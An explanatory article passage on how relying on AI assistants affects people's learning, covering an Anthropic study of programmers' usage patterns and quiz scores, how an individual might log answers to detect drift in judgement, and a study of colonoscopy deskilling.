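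Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the others didn't. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn. Finding errors is also the skill that the AI users would need most to check the assistant's code.

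Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation-then-comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code-explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 65% | 22 |
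| AI delegation | 4 | Had the AI write everything | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive AI reliance | 4 | Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. This doesn't show that they learned as much as they would have without AI, because the comparison is between the more successful AI users and everyone in the other group, including its weakest members.

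Generation-then-comprehension and delegation both begin with the AI writing the code and the programmer adopting it, so a record of accepted suggestions would look the same for both. The programmers who then asked questions took four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated and scored 47 points higher. If asking questions caused the whole difference, the extra time was well spent. But only two people worked this way, and both chose to, so they may have been more curious or better at learning from code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes in its overview of such studies that this experiment only observed how people used AI. A direct test would assign some programmers to ask questions about the generated code and others to move straight on.

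People who asked the AI to debug or verify their code learned least and took longest. They left the checking to the same AI instead of doing it themselves. They may also have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment may have encouraged participants to delegate work to the AI. They told participants to work as fast as they could and paid each a flat $150, so participants had little reason to learn more about Trio than the tasks required. The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group remembered later.

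### Keeping a log of first answers

Ruth can look for changes in her judgement by keeping a log of the first answers she writes before opening the chat, the chatbot's answers and, where she can find them, the correct ones. Without the correct answers, the log can mislead her, because if her first answers agree with the chatbot's more and more often, she may be learning from it or picking up its mistakes.

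Suppose she logs her guesses about jars of sweets, and the chatbot tends to guess 20% too high. These made-up figures show what she might find after a few months.

| What happened | Her average error | Spread of her guesses around that average |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 15% |
| Her intuition shifted towards the chatbot's | 12% too high | 15% |
| She lost skill or stopped trying | 0% | 25% |

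With these figures, about 25 guesses from each period would usually be enough to detect the shift. Falls in accuracy on right-or-wrong questions are much harder to detect. Ruth would need about 290 questions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% correct. Budzyń and colleagues had too few colonoscopies per doctor to judge individuals reliably. Teams can pool their cases, although the team's average may not show one person's decline.

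Ruth could do some questions with no chatbot available to find out whether she is only trying less because help is coming. If she does as well on those as she used to, she still has the skill. A team could include cases that its AI is known to get wrong, since people who have picked up the AI's errors should do especially badly on them. It could also avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy study by introducing the AI to some members a few months before others, because if the cases become harder, both groups should do worse.

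People may notice changes in their habits before any change in their results. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, respondents said that when they programmed with AI, they stepped through code with a debugger less often and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI. These are self-reports, but they suggest that someone can keep fixing bugs while getting less practice at tracing them by hand.

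Regularly working without AI may reveal a decline in skill without preventing it. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those procedures. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent such a loss of skill.
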